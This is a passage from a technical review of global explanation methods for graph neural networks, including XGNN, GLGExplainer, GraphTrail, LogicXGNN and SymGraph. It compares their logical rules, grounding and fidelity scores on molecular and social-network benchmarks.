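A reader can't work out a prediction from this list. Suppose each ring atom adds 0.5 to the mutagenic score's lead over the non-mutagenic score, each nitro atom adds 0.2, and a constant subtracts 4. Nitrobenzene has six ring atoms and three nitro atoms, so its lead is 3 + 0.6 − 4 = −0.4 and it counts as non-mutagenic. If the constant subtracts only 2, the lead is 1.6 and nitrobenzene counts as mutagenic, but the list is the same. The lists for two classes can also overlap. Some high-degree neurons in the IMDB-Binary network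 have positive weights for both genres, so they belong on both lists.

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, instead look for a graph that the network assigns to a class with the highest possible probability:

$$G^* = \underset{G}{\arg\max}\ P(f(G) = c)$$

Similar methods for images adjust pixels gradually, which doesn't work for graphs because an edge is either present or absent. XGNN therefore trains a second GNN to build graphs one edge at a time. For molecules, it can start from a single carbon atom. At each step, it either joins two existing atoms or attaches a new one. Its reward rises with the class probability and falls if the graph breaks a rule, such as an atom having more bonds than its valency allows.

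Each graph from XGNN comes with the network's score, so anyone can check that the pattern is enough to produce the prediction. XGNN also needs no list of concepts and could find a pattern that nobody thought to include. Yuan and colleagues say that a few small graphs take much less time to study than explanations of many separate examples, but are less precise. The neuron list separates the explanation into individual concepts, each with a written description, a match score and a real example graph from the dataset. It also avoids training a second opaque network to explain the first.

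Xuanyuan and colleagues compared the two by inspection, without a score. XGNN's graphs for "mutagenic" had no carbon rings. On IMDB-Binary, no generated graph scored above 0.8 for romance, even after careful tuning, and for action XGNN never generated more than one node (a single actor). The missing rings may be informative, although Xuanyuan and colleagues count all these results against XGNN. If the network gives a graph without rings a high mutagenic score, it doesn't need rings for that prediction. The single-node graph could be the result of a failed search or a graph that the network classifies as action.

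### From lists to formulas

*Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) replaced the list with a logical formula. Its system, GLGExplainer, first runs PGExplainer on every graph to find the edges that matter most for the GNN's prediction. These edges usually form a few separate fragments. A second GNN turns each fragment into a vector, and training groups the vectors around a small number of prototypes. A third network then learns to predict the original GNN's answer from the prototypes present in each graph, and GLGExplainer converts this network into a formula.

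One test of GLGExplainer used BAMultiShapes, a set of 1,000 random graphs with houses, grids and wheels attached. A graph belongs to class 1 if it contains exactly two of the three shapes, and to class 0 otherwise. GLGExplainer matched 96% of the GNN's test predictions. Its formula wrongly put graphs with all three shapes in class 1, but the GNN had made the same mistake on every such graph in the training data. The formula therefore reproduced an error in the network that the correct labels would not have revealed.

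On Mutagenicity the fidelity was 81%, and the formula amounted to "mutagenic if there is a nitro fragment". The rule is less of a discovery than it seems, because Azzolin and colleagues chose the cut-off for important edges on this dataset by comparing the resulting fragments with motifs already known to matter.

*GraphTrail* (Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, 2024) objects that GLGExplainer depends on explanations of single graphs and that its clusters often contain dissimilar fragments. GraphTrail instead uses computation trees as concepts. A node's computation tree contains every walk of up to $L$ steps from that node, where $L$ is the number of layers. Nodes with the same tree get the same vector, so a dataset has at most one candidate concept per node, whereas the number of possible subgraphs grows exponentially.

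GraphTrail ranks the trees by Shapley value, the average improvement in the network's predictions when a tree joins a random selection of the others. It then runs an evolutionary search for a short formula that combines the top trees with AND, OR, NOT and XOR. *Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks* (Pluska, Welke and colleagues, 2024), published the same year, also extracts a logic-based model from a trained GNN.

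Readers of a GraphTrail formula see subgraphs rather than trees, but different subgraphs can produce the same tree. For example, matching carbons in decalin and bicyclopentyl, two molecules that message passing can't tell apart, have identical trees at every depth. Turning an abstract concept back into something visible in the data is called grounding, and this step can make an accurate formula useless.

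### How LogicXGNN builds its rules

Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogicXGNN*, designed their method around grounding. They first posted it in March 2025, and a version appeared at a conference in 2026. The method has six steps:

1. Average the last-layer vectors of each graph's nodes, and fit a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from these averages. Keep the neurons and thresholds from a tree with at least 95% accuracy.
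2. Apply the same thresholds to every node. Each selected neuron counts as 1 if its value reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't, which gives the node an activation pattern.
3. Cut out the node's neighbourhood, as far as the network's layers reach, and ignore the labels. Compute a hash, a short code that is the same for neighbourhoods of the same shape.
4. Combine the shape code and the activation pattern into a predicate. A graph satisfies the predicate if at least one of its nodes has both.
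5. Fit a second decision tree that predicts the class from the predicates present in each graph. Each path through the tree is a rule.
6. Where nodes have the same shape code but different activation patterns, fit another tree to find which input features separate them.

The last step treats positions in a neighbourhood as equivalent if the shape's symmetry makes them interchangeable. In nitrobenzene, the nitrogen and C1 both have three neighbours that aren't bonded to one another, so their one-step neighbourhoods have the same shape. The three outer positions are interchangeable, so only the number of atoms of each element matters. The nitrogen's neighbours are one carbon and two oxygens, while C1's are two carbons and a nitrogen. If the selected neuron is active at the nitrogen but not at C1, the tree might return "at least one outer atom is an oxygen".

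Geng and colleagues illustrate the method with five small graphs whose nodes have two input features, degree and a type, A or B. A network with one layer and two neurons classifies all five correctly. The first decision tree needs only one of the neurons, with a threshold of 0.18. Combining that neuron's activations with the shape codes gives six predicates. Two of them, $p_1$ and $p_2$, have the same shape, a node with a single neighbour, but the neuron is inactive for $p_1$ and active for $p_2$. The grounding tree distinguishes them by the type of the central node, which is A for $p_1$ and B for $p_2$.

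The second decision tree uses only $p_3$, which describes a node that activates the neuron and has two neighbours. The tree assigns a graph to class 1 if it contains such a node, and to class 0 otherwise. No other predicate in the example describes a node with two neighbours, so the rule can drop the activation condition and become "class 1 if some node has degree 2".

The rule is correct for all five graphs, but the network may compute something different. The predicates record only whether a pattern is present, while mean pooling measures how common it is. Suppose the network predicts class 1 when the neuron's average over all nodes is at least 0.18, and the neuron has the value 1 at nodes of degree 2 and 0 elsewhere. If one node in five has degree 2, the average is 0.2 and the network predicts class 1. If one in ten does, the average is 0.1 and the network predicts class 0, but the rule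 assigns both graphs to class 1.

### Measuring fidelity in the data

Azzolin and colleagues and Armgaan and colleagues measured fidelity among abstract concepts, before grounding. Geng and colleagues instead apply the final rule to each test graph, using the subgraphs or conditions that a reader would see. They call the result data-grounded fidelity:

$$\text{Fid}_{\mathcal{D}} = \frac{\sum_G w_{y(G)}\,\mathbb{I}\big(\hat y_{\text{rule}}(G) = y(G)\big)}{\sum_G w_{y(G)}}$$

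Here $y(G)$ is the network's prediction, $\hat y_{\text{rule}}(G)$ is the rule's, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise. The weights $w$ stop the larger class from dominating the score. If the network assigns 90 graphs to one class and 10 to the other, a rule that always predicts the larger class agrees with it 90% of the time, but its weighted score is 50%. A graph that satisfies the rules of both classes, or of neither, counts as an error.

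The table compares fidelity before and after grounding, in percent. The last column gives the accuracy of the GCNs that the rules are meant to explain.

| Dataset | LogicXGNN, grounded | GraphTrail, before / after | GLGExplainer, before / after | GCN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 82.7 | 84.7 / 79.8 | 57.5 / 31.1 | 80.5 |
| BBBP | 85.3 | 97.2 / 50.0 | 52.5 / no rules | 80.9 |
| Mutagenicity | 81.4 | 73.9 / 65.9 | 62.2 / 39.0 | 78.7 |
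| NCI1 (anticancer activity) | 73.8 | 68.7 / 60.0 | 58.1 / 9.6 | 70.6 |
| IMDB-Binary | 74.2 | 66.7 / 35.4 | 53.5 / 0.0 | 74.5 |

GraphTrail's result on BBBP shows why grounding matters. Its formula matched 97.2% of predictions when it used computation trees, but scored exactly 50% when it used subgraphs. None of the subgraphs was chemically valid, so none could occur in a real molecule, and the formula gave every molecule the same class. GLGExplainer can score below 50% because it has rules for both classes, and a molecule may satisfy both or neither.

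The comparison disadvantages the older methods more than the table suggests. Geng and colleagues traced GraphTrail's invalid subgraphs to a bug in its code, which pairs atoms with positions by their order in a list. A comment in the code marks that step as incorrect. The 50% therefore reflects the bug as well as the idea behind GraphTrail. Their paper also contradicts itself, describing all of GraphTrail's subgraphs for Mutagenicity as invalid in the introduction but reporting 61.9% as valid in the results.

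Geng and colleagues' rerun of GLGExplainer gave 57.5% on BAMultiShapes before grounding, compared with the 96% Azzolin and colleagues had reported, and 62.2% on Mutagenicity, compared with 81%. Geng and colleagues nevertheless describe their reproduction as largely consistent with the original. They had to regenerate the fragments because the published code doesn't include that step, and they found the results very sensitive to settings and random seeds.

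The test favours LogicXGNN in two other ways. The older methods must find an exact copy of a subgraph, while LogicXGNN can also accept any neighbourhood of the right shape that meets its grounding conditions. Geng and colleagues also report the best of LogicXGNN's results across different tree depths.

It is much faster than GraphTrail, taking about ten minutes on Mutagenicity where GraphTrail took five and a half hours. It was also the only one of the three to finish within 12 hours on three datasets with up to 203,000 graphs. It scored 87.4% on Reddit threads, 65.0% on networks of GitHub developers and 59.7% on networks of Twitch users, though the individual Twitch runs listed in the paper average 56.8%. Both Twitch figures are close to the 50% that a rule would get by always giving the same answer.

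### What the scores leave unexplained

On Mutagenicity, the rules fail to match almost a fifth of the network's predictions, and on IMDB-Binary about a quarter. The IMDB-Binary figure is surprising because Xuanyuan and colleagues trained a different network on that dataset and found that nearly all its active neurons matched simple degree concepts. But good descriptions of neurons may not produce a good rule if the rule leaves out how often each concept occurs and how strongly each neuron responds. The decision trees described earlier, which used counts of activation rules, matched 87% of another network's predictions on the same molecules as Mutagenicity, but their inputs were sets of numbered neurons rather than chemical structures.

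Judging by the last column of the table, a rule could score about as well as LogicXGNN by describing the dataset rather than the network. A rule that gave every graph's true label would agree with a network whenever the network was right. For the Mutagenicity GCN, that would be 78.7% of the time, compared with 81.4% for LogicXGNN. The two figures are also similar on the other datasets.

Rules that capture something specific to the network should agree with its predictions more often than with the true labels. LogicXGNN's rules do this on NCI1, where they match 73.8% of the predictions and 63.6% of the labels, and on BBBP, where they match 85.3% and 78.1%. On these two datasets, then, the rules do capture something specific to the network. On IMDB-Binary they match 74.2% of both, so there is no such evidence.

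LogicXGNN may also miss the kind of mistake that GLGExplainer found on BAMultiShapes because, according to its paper, it builds its rules from training graphs that the network classifies correctly. If the network misclassifies every graph with a house, a grid and a wheel, those graphs are left out of the table that the second decision tree learns from.

High fidelity is sometimes easy to achieve. On BAMultiShapes, LogicXGNN reached 100% fidelity for a GAT and for GraphSAGE, another message-passing network, but both networks were only 47.5% accurate. They probably gave nearly every graph the same class, which a rule can reproduce without using any concepts.

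Some of the rules are also hard to read. The true rule for class 1 of BAMultiShapes has three parts: house and wheel, house and grid, or wheel and grid. At a tree depth of five, LogicXGNN's rules have nearly twenty parts, and one of their predicates is numbered 4,495. Geng and colleagues matched some of these parts to pairs of shapes and report that the full rule appears at a depth of ten. A reader would have to look up the shape and grounding conditions of each predicate to see this.

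The shape codes can separate graphs that the network can't, such as decalin and bicyclopentyl. A rule based on these codes could put the two molecules in different classes, although the network must make the same prediction for both. Such a rule might still have high fidelity, because few datasets contain many such pairs.

### Models built from structural concepts

SymGraph, introduced by Geng and colleagues in February 2026, avoids the problem of fidelity by making the rules themselves the model. Like LogicXGNN, it builds predicates from the shape of each node's neighbourhood and the labels in it, but it doesn't start from a trained network. It counts how many nodes in the graph satisfy each predicate, and a decision tree predicts the class from these counts. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate settings, determines how finely to divide neighbourhoods of the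 same shape.

Geng and colleagues also tried replacing the single tree with a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Model | Mutagenicity | NCI1 | BBBP | PROTEINS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.6 | 76.0 | 86.1 | 71.1 |
| GIN | 83.0 | 81.2 | 87.7 | 68.5 |
| SymGraph, single tree | 81.4 | 76.8 | 87.1 | 72.9 |
| SymGraph, random forest | 84.8 | 84.7 | 89.5 | 78.9 |

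The single tree is the version a person can read. It trails GIN by 0.6 to 4.4 points on the three molecular datasets and beats it on PROTEINS. The random forest is the most accurate model on all four, but it predicts by a vote among many trees, so no single rule explains its answer. Geng and colleagues attribute the forest's lead over GIN to patterns that message passing can't detect. But the single tree uses the same kind of predicates and doesn't beat GIN on the molecular datasets, so much of the forest's gain may come from combining trees. The GNNs in this comparison were also small, with 32 neurons per layer.

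Counting the occurrences of each predicate improves accuracy, as one would expect from the mean pooling example. When SymGraph's single tree received only the presence or absence of each predicate, its accuracy fell from 72.9% to 66.7% on PROTEINS and from 81.4% to 80.1% on Mutagenicity.

SymGraph's patterns on Mutagenicity include aromatic nitro groups, nitroso groups and three-membered rings that contain an atom other than carbon, all of which chemists associate with DNA damage. The patterns can be written directly in SMARTS, a notation chemists use to search for molecular structures.

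In exchange, SymGraph is limited to neighbourhoods of one or two steps, because larger ones would produce too many distinct shapes, each occurring in only a few graphs. A two-step neighbourhood can contain a ring of at most five atoms, so it never includes a whole benzene ring. Shapes must also match exactly. Adding a methyl group two bonds away changes an atom's shape code, and if the new shape never occurred in the training data, SymGraph has no predicate for it. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching may generalise poorly to noisy graphs, and use a more flexible encoding to classify individual nodes.

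*Interpretable GNN with Stable Concepts as Neurons* (Kuznetsov and Zueva, August 2026) uses "concept" in a different sense, from formal concept analysis, where it means a set of objects together with everything they have in common. A concept's Δ-stability is the smallest number of objects whose removal leaves the rest with more in common. If ten birds share feathers and egg-laying, and nine of them also fly, removing the flightless one adds flight to what the rest share, so the Δ-stability is 1. Kuznetsov and Zueva keep concepts with high Δ-stability, on the grounds that such concepts depend less on a few unusual objects.

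In Kuznetsov and Zueva's model, the selected concepts determine which objects are connected in a graph, and a GCN processes that graph. A second GCN processes another graph that links similar objects, and a final layer combines the two results. Despite the paper's title, each concept doesn't correspond to one neuron. Kuznetsov and Zueva suggest tracing each concept's contribution through the activations but give no example.

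Kuznetsov and Zueva tested the network on seven small tables of data, such as measurements of irises and traits of zoo animals. Choosing concepts by Δ-stability instead of frequency raised the best accuracy from 80.0% to 87.1% on the animals, from 82.6% to 94.7% on soybean diseases and from 81.7% to 83.2% on irises. On the other four tables, both methods chose the same concepts. They give no results for an ordinary GNN, so it is unknown how much accuracy, if any, the design loses. Their concepts are also combinations of table entries, such as having feathers and laying eggs, rather than properties of a graph's structure.
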